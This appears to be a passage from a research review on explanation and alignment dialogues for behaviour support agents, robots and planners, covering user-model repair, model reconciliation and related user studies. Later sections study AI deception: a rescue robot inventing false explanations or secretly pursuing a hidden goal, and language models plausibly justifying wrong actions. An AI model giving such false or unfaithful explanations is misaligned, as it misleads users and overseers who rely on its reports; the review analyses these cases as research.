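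Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, call this kind of mismatch a *misalignment*, meaning that the agent's support does not match what the user needs or wants. In an *alignment dialogue*, the agent and user try to correct it. The cause may be faulty reasoning by the agent, a user model that was wrong from the start, or a later change, such as in the weather or the user's mood or goals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that what people want at the moment can conflict with what they need in the long term, and they leave open which the agent should follow.

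### How the agent arrives at a run

*Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) presents a dialogue for finding and correcting the cause of a misalignment inside the agent. The agent uses *default logic*, a formal way of reasoning with assumptions that normally hold but have exceptions. It stores facts that it treats as certain, including which actions achieve each goal, and assumption rules of the form "if A is true and nothing contradicts B, assume B". When these rules allow several results, the agent chooses between them using an order of preference.

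*Defining an Adaptable Framework for Behaviour Support Agents in Default Logic* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such an agent, which recommends one workout a day. If the user's blood pressure is elevated, the agent sets the goal of a higher-intensity workout (running or lifting weights). Otherwise it sets the goal of a lower-intensity workout (yoga or walking). This user prefers running to weights, and yoga to walking. The agent works out the situation first, then the goal and then the action, so when the user's blood pressure is elevated, it sets the higher-intensity goal and then recommends a run.

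Suppose the agent also assumes the weather is dry unless it has other information, and has a rule that suggests running only in dry weather.

### Tracing an objection to its source

The dialogue starts when the user rejects a recommendation. The agent states the goal, the action and the parts of the situation it relied on. For example, it recommends a run as a higher-intensity workout because the user's blood pressure is elevated and the weather is dry. The user then marks the item that is wrong.

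Next, the agent checks whether that item follows from its stored facts. If so, the agent shows the smallest set of facts that imply it, and the user deletes any that are wrong. If not, the item came from an assumption, so the agent asks what it should have concluded instead. The user can pick from suggestions, name something else or say "anything except that".

Once the user has named an alternative, the agent looks for the reason it did not reach it.

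| What the agent finds | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| It ranked the alternative lower | The user wants to lift weights, but the agent ranks running higher | It shows the preference responsible, and the user can change it |
| No rule leads to the alternative | The user wants to swim, which the agent has never considered | It asks when swimming is suitable and how it ranks |
| Other information rules the alternative out | The user wants yoga, which is not a higher-intensity workout | It shows the conflicting information, and the user marks the faulty item |
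| The rule for the alternative has an unmet condition | The user wants to run in drizzle, but the rule requires dry weather | It names the condition, and the user can add it as a fact or ask why it does not hold |

The last row shows a gap in the design. A user who doesn't mind drizzle wants the agent to drop the condition, but the dialogue's only options are to record that the weather is dry, which is false, or to keep asking about it.

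Wolff and colleagues had not tested the dialogue with users. They assessed it against a published list of properties of good explanations, and argued that its explanations are correct and complete because they come from formal proofs. A proof shows that a recommendation follows from what the agent has stored, but not that users will mark the right item or that the fixed answers will include what they want to say, which Wolff and colleagues planned to study.

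### Three repairs for one sentence

Wolff and colleagues point out that a user who says "I don't want to go running because it is raining" can mean at least three things, each of which requires a different repair.

| What the user means | What the agent lacks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| You haven't noticed the rain | A fact | Record that it is raining, so that the rule about dry weather no longer suggests a run |
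| I would rather not run in the rain | A preference | Rank weights above running when it rains |
| Running in the rain is not an option | A rule | Rule out running when it rains |

If the agent chooses the right repair, it will recommend weights today in all three cases. The preference and the ban lead to different advice when the user can't lift weights because the gym is closed. An agent that has learned only the preference will still recommend a run, because nothing else would meet the higher-intensity goal. An agent that has learned the ban can't meet that goal, so it will fall back on the lower-intensity one and recommend yoga. Recording the rain should affect only today's advice.

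A repair can take several steps even when its meaning is clear. The agent in the 2024 paper starts with no concept of rain, so Wolff and colleagues make five changes. They record that it is raining, add the assumption that it is normally dry, delete the rule that suggests running in any weather, add one that suggests it only in dry weather, and restore the preference for running over weights. These changes still don't rule out running in the rain. If the user couldn't lift weights, the agent would recommend it, because its plan for a higher-intensity workout requires either running or weights.

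An agent with no concept of rain could also mislead the user during the dialogue. Its explanation would not mention the weather, so the user might mark the run as the faulty item and ask for weights instead. The agent would find that it had ranked weights below running and offer to change that preference. If the user agreed, the agent could then recommend weights on sunny days too.

### What people think of alignment dialogues

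Chen and colleagues showed written examples of alignment dialogues to 13 adults, with an average age of 26, in two online focus groups. The participants read six scenarios about a man called John. The agent asked only about the immediate reason for John's decision in some versions, and then also asked about his values, such as comfort, in others.

Most participants found the deeper questions annoying or beside the point, even when they understood why the agent was asking. Some thought the agent sounded sarcastic when it acknowledged John's values. Participants preferred the agent to suggest an alternative.

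However, the alternative has to fit the objection. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account of the study, quotes a participant who was annoyed that the agent responded to the complaint about running in the rain by suggesting another outdoor activity. This person's problem was being outdoors, so all three repairs above, which concern only running, would be too narrow.

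The groups were small, their members were young, and they read conversations instead of taking part in them. *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which 234 people talked to a simple agent themselves. Each person gave a health goal and three situations in which they might fail to stick to it, and the agent discussed one of those situations with them.

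The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three styles of dialogue. In the open style, the agent asked four broad questions, such as "Why is it important to you?" In the focused style, it asked separately about social influences, the circumstances and personal values. The multiple-choice style had the same three questions with lists of answers. The agent then summarised the person's reasons. Chen (2026), in *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, reports these average ratings:

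| Rating | Open | Focused | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of the dialogue (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy of the summary (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of the summary (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Pride in one's efforts (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |

Compared with the focused style, people liked the open dialogue significantly less and felt less pride after it, while those choosing from lists thought the summary was less complete. The style made no significant difference to shame or guilt, although the researchers had expected open questions to increase them. Wolff and colleagues' design may have the same problem with completeness, because it also relies partly on ready-made options.

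Asking "why?" was also a poor way to learn about circumstances such as the weather. Of the replies to the first open question, 83 per cent contained something new, but only about 11 per cent mentioned new circumstances. When the agent asked about circumstances directly, the figure was about 15 per cent. Both figures may be low partly because people had already described the situation before these questions.

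The experiment measured what people said and how they felt about saying it. The agent gave no advice afterwards, so the results don't show whether any of the three styles would have led to better recommendations.

### A robot that takes its user's word

When a user objects to an explanation from Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot, what happens next depends on what the robot got wrong.

If the user says that the robot has overlooked an object, a vision model searches for it in the camera image. If the model finds the object, it suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view, so that the robot's usual detection system can register the object. If the model can't find the object, or moving doesn't help, the robot adds the object to its records anyway and then asks the user to show where it is by steering the arm towards it.

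If the disagreement is about the state of something, such as whether the microwave is open, the robot replaces its belief with the user's. If the robot has never learned to recognise a type of object or perform an action, the user usually needs an expert to fix the problem.

In simulation, the researchers ran 16 examples of a missing object three times each, and the robot's suggestions for recovery were correct 78 per cent of the time. Many of the errors seemed to be bad advice about where to move the wheelchair. The researchers also acted as users of the real robot. After they corrected it about a cup and a thermos, it offered the grasps it had blocked, and they completed both. They left out the camera search in this demonstration. The simulated tests scored the robot's suggestions, so they don't show what happens after it accepts a false correction.

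If the user wrongly corrects the robot by insisting that the microwave is open, the robot may allow an action that pushes a cup against the closed door. The risk is lower with this robot because the user guides each action and can stop when something looks wrong. A robot working alone in another room would need to check the door first.

### Should the agent remember the change?

Suppose roadworks block the user's usual running route. Wolff and colleagues show two ways to update the exercise agent. It can store the fact that running is impossible or delete the rule that suggests running. Either way, it recommends weights today. When the roadworks end, removing the stored fact restores the old advice. If the agent deleted the rule instead, the user has to teach it again that running is an option and where running ranks. Deleting the rule makes sense only if the user has given up running.

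*Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduling agent whose user wants to exercise once a day but is too sick to do so. The new fact contradicts the stored goal, so the agent has to delete either the goal or the rule that defines when the user has met it. A three-day cold could therefore leave the agent without a working exercise goal for the rest of the year.

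These updates are permanent unless someone reverses them, and Wolff and colleagues left temporary exceptions for later work. The agent could ask whether today is an exception, but people in Chen and colleagues' focus groups found that question weird. It could instead let each kind of fact expire after a set time, such as a few hours for rain and a few days for a cold. It could also wait until the user has made the same choice several times before asking about a lasting preference, because the reason for the question would then be more obvious.

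### Which parts should a user be able to edit?

Wolff and colleagues want users to control what their agents know, but they warn that some changes could make an agent useless or unsafe. This can easily happen, as in one update from their 2024 example, where the user adds rest as an unconditional goal and ranks it above all others. The agent then recommends no exercise today or on any later day, even though the user's blood pressure is elevated.

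The realignment dialogue makes such changes more likely because it ends only when the agent updates. The user can't end it by accepting the explanation and deciding to go for a run. Suppose the user wants an easy day and asks for yoga. The agent explains that yoga doesn't meet the higher-intensity goal it chose because of the blood pressure reading, and invites the user to mark the faulty item. If the user marks the reading, the agent deletes it, goes back to assuming that blood pressure is normal, and recommends yoga.

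How far an agent should defer to its user depends on what the user is likely to know. Users know best what they enjoy, and they can usually see whether it is raining. They can't reliably feel their own blood pressure, so if they object to a reading, the agent should take another one rather than delete the first. A doctor may need to approve any change to a rule that links blood pressure to exercise.

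Wolff and colleagues planned to study how to protect some of the agent's knowledge while explaining the limits to users and looking for compromises. They had already proposed one kind of compromise in the paper on the scheduling agent. When users are certain about a change, the agent enforces it. When they only want to know whether they could avoid jogging, the agent keeps its three existing schedules and adds a fourth that preserves the exercise goal, with the gym in the morning and reading in the afternoon.

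Users would also make better decisions if they could see an edit's effects in advance. The realignment dialogue leaves out "what if?" questions because the agent would have to recalculate its advice for every possible change. But it has to recalculate after an update anyway, so it could do so beforehand and warn the user that, without the blood pressure reading, it will recommend yoga every day until it gets a new reading.

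## Where do the idealised models of users and agents fail?

The exercise agent changes what it has stored when its user objects, even if the user is wrong. Most other explanation methods assume that the agent is right and that the user will accept, remember and correctly apply whatever it tells them. Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated, but Vasileiou and colleagues list three behind model reconciliation: the agent's model is correct, the agent has at least an approximation of the user's model, and neither model involves uncertainty. They defend the first by saying that the explanation comes from the agent's own perspective.

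That defence does not help a user who is right. If a faulty sensor reports that an open corridor is blocked, model reconciliation will replace the user's true belief with the robot's false one, and the robot's detour will then be the best plan in both the user's model and the robot's. The best remedy is to let the user correct the agent, as the alignment dialogues do.

### Users who skip a step

Dennis and Oren's proof that some dialogue leads to the cause of a mismatch assumes that both participants apply the program's rules without error, which people often don't. Suppose the rover and its user both know that the terrain ahead became unsafe at time 15. The user also knows that the plan for driving to the site requires safe terrain, but doesn't connect the two facts and so expects the rover to drive on.

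| Time | Robot's trace | User's trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Terrain no longer safe | Terrain no longer safe |
| 16 | No plan applies | Plan for driving to the site |
| 17 | Does nothing | Drives to the site |

If the user asks why the rover did not drive to the site, they eventually have to state the three beliefs in the plan's condition, as in the original rover dialogue. They can say that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching the site, but not that the terrain was safe, because participants can assert only what is in their own trace. The user then has no legal reply, so the dialogue stalls.

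The user only needs a reminder that the plan requires safe terrain. But under the rules, the robot can deny that the terrain was safe only after the user has claimed it was, and this user knows it wasn't. Dennis and Oren define five kinds of disagreement, and these two traces show two of them at times 15 to 17, a different plan and a different action. The traces contain no difference in beliefs, perceptions, available plans or priorities that would explain either.

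Xu and colleagues' later version of the dialogue records beliefs that follow from other beliefs, so a deduction the user failed to make should show up as a missing belief. It still couldn't represent this user, who has the right belief but doesn't use it.

### Users who can't find the best plan

Model reconciliation requires even more of the user's reasoning. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the original method assumes that users can reason as well as the planner. The program stops explaining once its plan is the best one in the corrected user model, even if a person couldn't work out that it is the best.

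They describe two ways of helping users with the reasoning itself. One is to let the user ask about particular alternatives, and the other is to simplify the problem, for example by leaving out details that don't affect the answer or by naming an intermediate goal that the user's alternative can't reach. Some later versions of model reconciliation use the alternative in the user's question to choose the simplest description that shows what is wrong with that alternative.

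Less exact reasoning can also make a user easier to satisfy. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) suggests allowing for users' different abilities by accepting plans that are close to the best. With a margin of ε, the condition for a complete explanation becomes:

C(π, U + E) ≤ C\*(U + E) + ε

In the parcel example, the user who has heard that the corridor is blocked thinks the stairs would take four minutes and the lift five. If a difference of one minute doesn't bother them, ε is 1, and the robot can stop after one fact instead of two. The margin doesn't help a user who can't estimate the times at all and so needs to hear the comparison.

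### Users with more than one expectation

Many of these programs predict what a user expects by using a planner to find the best plan in the user model. If two plans tie for best, the planner returns one of them, and the program treats it as the only plan the user expects. The robot may then explain a choice that would not have puzzled the user.

*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that checks whether any of the best plans in the user model begins with the same steps as the robot's plan. Listing all the best plans would take too long, so the program solves two planning problems, one to find the cost of the best plan and one to find the cost of the best plan that starts with the robot's steps. If the two costs are equal, those steps need no explanation.

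Across ten test problems, this program gave 31 facts in total, compared with 50 for a similar one that assumed a single expected plan. The paper also reports 48 facts for the smallest complete explanations, but that can't be the minimum. A complete explanation only has to make the robot's plan tie for best, and this program did that with 31 facts. The program that produced the 48 presumably also looked for an exact match with one plan.

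Even this improvement relies on users who can see that two plans are equally good. A user who expected the robot to go left may still ask why it went right.

### Users who can take in only so much

An explanation in model reconciliation is a set of facts, so their order and timing make no difference. The method also assumes that the user remembers every fact. A monotonic explanation stays valid when the user learns more true facts, but not when the user forgets one. If the parcel robot's user forgets that the robot can't climb, the stairs will look like the best route again.

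Zakershahrak and colleagues reduce the burden on the user's memory by spreading an explanation out while the agent acts. In their example, a man wakes up with no coffee beans, an early meeting, a presentation near lunchtime and a broken car. His voice assistant mentions the beans when he is about to make coffee and the meeting when he is about to cook breakfast, rather than listing everything at once.

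The program finds the first step where the robot's plan differs from the one the user expects. Just before that step, it gives the user the facts that explain it, then looks for the next difference. A fact given later could make an earlier step look wrong, so the strictest version chooses facts that avoid this. A simpler version explains only the next action, on the assumption that a busy user won't look back at earlier steps.

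Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated rover and mark which of its 30 actions seemed questionable. The instructions left out some facts about the rover, such as its limited storage and need to calibrate the camera. Two of the actions were random and really were questionable. Participants also had to solve three spatial puzzles, which made the task more demanding. The researchers excluded 56 people who failed to identify the random actions, leaving 94.

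| When people received the facts | People | Actions questioned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 19 | 7.3 | 80% |
| In random parts, spread evenly | 19 | 8.8 | 75% |
| Just before they mattered, keeping earlier steps explained | 20 | 5.3 | 86% |
| Just before they mattered, for the next action only | 18 | 5.3 | 85% |
| Just before they mattered, allowing for ties | 18 | 4.9 | 87% |

Spreading the facts evenly did worse than giving them all at once, so splitting up an explanation doesn't help by itself. A fact that arrives after the action it explains is probably too late. The well-timed explanations led to better judgements, and people who received them also reported a lower workload (*p* = 0.007). These explanations did not always contain fewer facts, as the strictest version gave six and the all-at-once explanation gave five.

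The analysis excluded participants who missed one or both random actions, so the only remaining errors were false alarms. This removed more than a third of the original participants, 10 to 12 from each group of 30. The study therefore shows that good timing stopped people from questioning sensible actions, but does not show that it helped them catch faulty ones.

The order of facts may matter too. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Amy, who suggests a shopping trip to Monica. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. Every statement is true, but the first two encourage a plan that the third rules out. The researchers suggest that listeners revise their plans after each fact, so a good order avoids sudden changes.

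Researchers collected explanations from people who had to guide someone out of a damaged building, and trained a program to reproduce the order in which people gave the facts. The program matched the order in 23 of 27 new explanations. In a second setting, 87 people had to find a safe route through a damaged nuclear plant after hearing which places were dangerous. The last column shows their average workload, where lower numbers mean less effort.

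| Order of the facts | Found the correct route | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 (96%) | 42 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) | 52 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 (67%) | 58 |

Zakershahrak and colleagues report that the learned order significantly reduced workload. The evidence that it helped people find the route is weaker, because a difference as large as the one between the learned and random orders could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.25 on a standard exact test). The researchers also discarded 76 of the 163 responses because participants failed a check question or took more than four minutes. If a confusing order slowed people down, the time limit removed some of the participants whom the order had confused. The three remaining groups are also very unequal.

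### Facts that count the same but matter differently

Model reconciliation usually looks for the explanation with the fewest facts, which treats every fact as equally valuable. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, tested whether people also value all facts equally. An explanation can correct the user's beliefs about the situation, the robot's goals or its abilities. People preferred explanations about the effects of actions. For the Fetch robot, one such fact is "tucking the arm lowers the body".

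The shortest explanation may also leave out too much. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) surveyed people about explanations that used an agent's beliefs, desires and "valuings" (what it prefers or considers important). People were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and there was evidence that single-factor explanations were too short. So the kitchen robot might do better to add that it prefers to make fewer trips, even if the shut door alone explains the detour.

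A designer could give each kind of fact a weight and choose the explanation with the lowest total weight instead of the one with the fewest facts. The weights would have to come from studies of users, and the explanation people prefer isn't necessarily one they understand better.

### Users who don't believe the agent

Model reconciliation and DR-Arg both assume that the user accepts whatever the agent says and drops any belief that contradicts it. But a user who walked down a corridor five minutes ago may not believe a robot that says the corridor is blocked.

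Vasileiou and colleagues offer a user model that allows for doubt. Each statement has a weight, and higher weights mean more certainty. The probability of a possible situation is proportional to *e* raised to the total weight of the statements that are true in it. Suppose the user's memory that the corridor is open has a weight of 2. Before the robot says anything, the probability that the user assigns to an open corridor is:

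e² / (e² + 1) = 88%

If the robot's claim that the corridor is blocked then enters the model with a weight of 1, the probability becomes:

e² / (e² + e) = 73%

The claim has made the user less sure but has not changed their mind. A robot with this user model could tell that it needs to do more than state the fact, such as show a picture of the blockage. The weights in this example are invented, and a real system would have to estimate how much each user trusts it.

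### When a false explanation works better

Model reconciliation avoids lies only because it requires every correction to agree with the agent's own model. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, describes what can happen without this requirement.

In their example, a supervisor outside a damaged building asks a robot inside for a photo of the swimming pool. The supervisor's old map shows direct paths from the engine room, but rubble now blocks them, so the robot plans a roundabout route. The supervisor asks why. Each of the following answers would make the robot's route look like the best one.

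| The robot's answer | Corrections | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| There is rubble here and here | 2 | Yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | No, the robot knows there is a door |
| Rubble is blocking that door | 1 | No, the robot has invented the rubble |

A program that looks for the shortest explanation would choose one of the false answers. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the first false answer a lie of omission, because it removes something from the robot's model, and the second a lie of commission, because it adds something. In ordinary language, both are false statements.

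A program is unlikely to start lying in this way by accident. A search for true explanations only has to consider the differences between the two models, so five differences give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If each model contains 20 items, a search that can also invent combinations of those items may have to consider up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that somebody has to program this kind of deception on purpose. However, a designer who allows false explanations can also drop the requirement that the plan be good. The same method could then persuade a user that almost any plan was the best available.

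A robot can also deceive its user without giving an explanation. In another version of the story, the robot climbs over the rubble and takes the route its supervisor expects, because it secretly wants to relax by the pool. Since its actions match the supervisor's expectations, a system that explains only mismatches would not explain them.

True explanations can also mislead by leaving things out. The supervisor in the example later discovers a collapsed wall that seems to offer a shorter way in, and the robot has to add that this way is blocked too. Sreedharan and colleagues note that an agent could be said to lie by omission if it keeps its explanations short by relying on the user's false beliefs. Unlike the false answers in the table, these omissions need no special programming, because they result from the search for a short explanation. In this case, the robot could have avoided the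 problem by giving a different explanation, also with two facts, that would have remained valid after the supervisor found the wall.

### Would people accept a white lie?

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 people to imagine two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a teammate could justify a strange route by listing several piles of rubble or, more briefly, by falsely claiming that a single door was blocked. Forty-nine participants imagined telling this lie to a human, 48 imagined telling it to a robot, and 50 judged a robot that told it to a human.

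People were most willing to lie to a robot, with about 60 per cent in favor. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, only people with a robot teammate still tended to approve. Across all scenarios, opinions clustered at the two ends of the scale, so there was no general agreement about misleading a teammate.

The participants were judging lies told to somebody else, and nobody was misled. The study therefore reveals little about how users would react if they discovered that their own robot had lied to them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the problem with medicine, where support for deceiving patients has declined and courts have usually ruled against doctors who failed to get proper consent. They suggest that designers either avoid deception or get the user's consent in advance. But a user who has agreed to occasional lies may have to wonder whether each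 explanation is true.

The study also included an explanation that was true, but the teammate had not used it when planning. The teammate could say that the left and right parts of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. Only 15 per cent of the people with a human teammate objected to this, and support was higher when a robot gave or received the explanation.

Such an explanation may still help the user of a planner. If the two parts did connect, the best route might well be different, so knowing that they don't helps the user predict what the robot will do next time. This works because the robot reliably chooses the best plan in its model. A plausible reason is much less useful if nobody knows how the agent makes its choices.

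### Agents whose reasons are not written down

When a BDI agent reports that it believed the door was shut, it can read that from the same stored belief that led it to select its plan. An agent built on a language model may have no such belief to look up. If its user asks why it did something, the model generates an answer the same way it generates any other text.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They give three reasons to doubt that language models' explanations are faithful. The models have no access to the process that produced their output. Asking for an explanation may change the decision itself. And because models tend to agree with their users and sometimes invent things, they can produce coherent but misleading reasons. Users may not notice, because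 people often find these explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong.

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested language models that explained the actions of a separate agent. This agent tracked demand for electricity in Germany and raised, lowered or held the amount generated. For each action, the language model received the agent's estimates of demand, the latest reading, the forecast and the action itself, then had to explain in one sentence why the agent had chosen it. In the prompt, the researchers presented the action as a deliberate choice, which implied that it was correct, and asked for practical implications instead of the mathematics.

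The researchers gave each model 20 wrong actions. An action counted as wrong if it went in the opposite direction to the next change in demand and the agent's own planner rated an action in the other direction higher.

| Model | Wrong actions justified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| Gemini | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |

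The models justified 51 of the 60 wrong actions. They typically described a mistake as a way to limit costs, smooth out demand or follow the forecast. The figures they quoted were correct, so a user who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

The prompt probably accounts for part of this result. Raval and colleagues did not try a neutral prompt, such as asking whether the action was consistent with the data, and they acknowledge that a model asked to justify something may simply be following its instructions. They did not record how they selected the 20 cases, and they wrote down the exact definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so current models may respond differently.

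The models also lacked some of the information they needed to spot the mistakes. They had the forecast, but not how demand changed next or how the planner had rated the other actions. A model that justifies a wrong action may also still give the agent's real reason for it. If the agent lowered generation because of a bad forecast, "it was following the forecast" may be an accurate explanation but a poor justification. The experiment therefore shows that the models rarely challenged an action when the prompt implied that it was right, but not how often they misreported why the agent had acted.

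The result still matters for explanation dialogues because a user who asks "Why did you do that?" also implies that there was a good reason. Raval and colleagues suggest making the model compare the action with the next-best one, which would turn the request into a contrastive question. They have not tested whether this helps.

### Checking a language model's reasons

A user can test the kitchen robot's stated reason by opening the dishwasher beforehand, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such tests are less reliable for language models. The same request can produce different results on different runs, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter the answer. The answer may also be based on the model's training rather than the information in the request.

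One run with the door open is therefore not enough to test the agent's explanation. Suppose the agent goes to the dishwasher first in nine of ten runs with the door shut and eight of ten with it open. The shut door then seems to have little to do with the detour, even if the agent gives it as the reason. If the agent goes there first in only one of the ten runs with the door open, its stated reason is much more credible. A careful tester would also reword the request without changing its meaning, to see how much the agent's behavior varies anyway.

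A safer design is to compute the reason separately and use the language model only to put it into words. The family scheduling system worked this way, and Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a similar design. They add that the model's wording still needs checking, because it may leave something out or add a cause that was not in the original explanation. This approach works only if there is a program or record from which to compute the reason, and a language model's actions may have neither.

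Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that an explanation can be useful as an argument for the user to evaluate, even if it doesn't faithfully describe the model's reasoning. This makes sense for claims the user can check. If a robot says it took a detour because a door was shut, the user can look at the door, and knowing that it is shut is useful whether or not it caused the detour. But the user can't check whether the shut door was the reason. A user who needs to know what the robot will do tomorrow depends on the stated reason being the real one, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

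### What the simple models are good for

Removing one assumption usually means adding another. For example, model-free reconciliation does not need a description of the user's beliefs, but Sreedharan and colleagues instead assume that users judge each step only by the current situation. Dropping an assumption can also make a system harder to use. Zakershahrak and colleagues' program, which keeps earlier steps explained, has to prepare the whole explanation in advance because it may need to go back and change earlier parts.

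Some false assumptions do little harm. In the rover study, one version of the program assumed that people never look back at earlier actions, which is surely untrue of many users. Yet people who received its explanations did about as well as those whose explanations took earlier steps into account. The task was short and demanding, so participants may have had little time to look back. The assumption could cause more trouble for someone who reviews a robot's work at the end of the day.

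Explanations can also help without removing every misunderstanding. In that study, people who received explanations with the best timing still questioned about three sensible actions each, compared with about five for those who heard everything at once. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) found that people also leave things out of their own explanations when they have to be brief.

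Simple models also make proofs possible. Dennis and Oren's proof works because every step in their program has a source, and no one could prove the same about a user whose reasoning might fail anywhere. The proof remains useful when a real user breaks its assumptions, because it shows what should have happened. In the rover dialogue, a user who follows the rules can always state every condition of the plan they expected. If a real user gives two of the three conditions and gets stuck, the robot can infer that they probably overlooked the third and remind them that the plan needs safe terrain.
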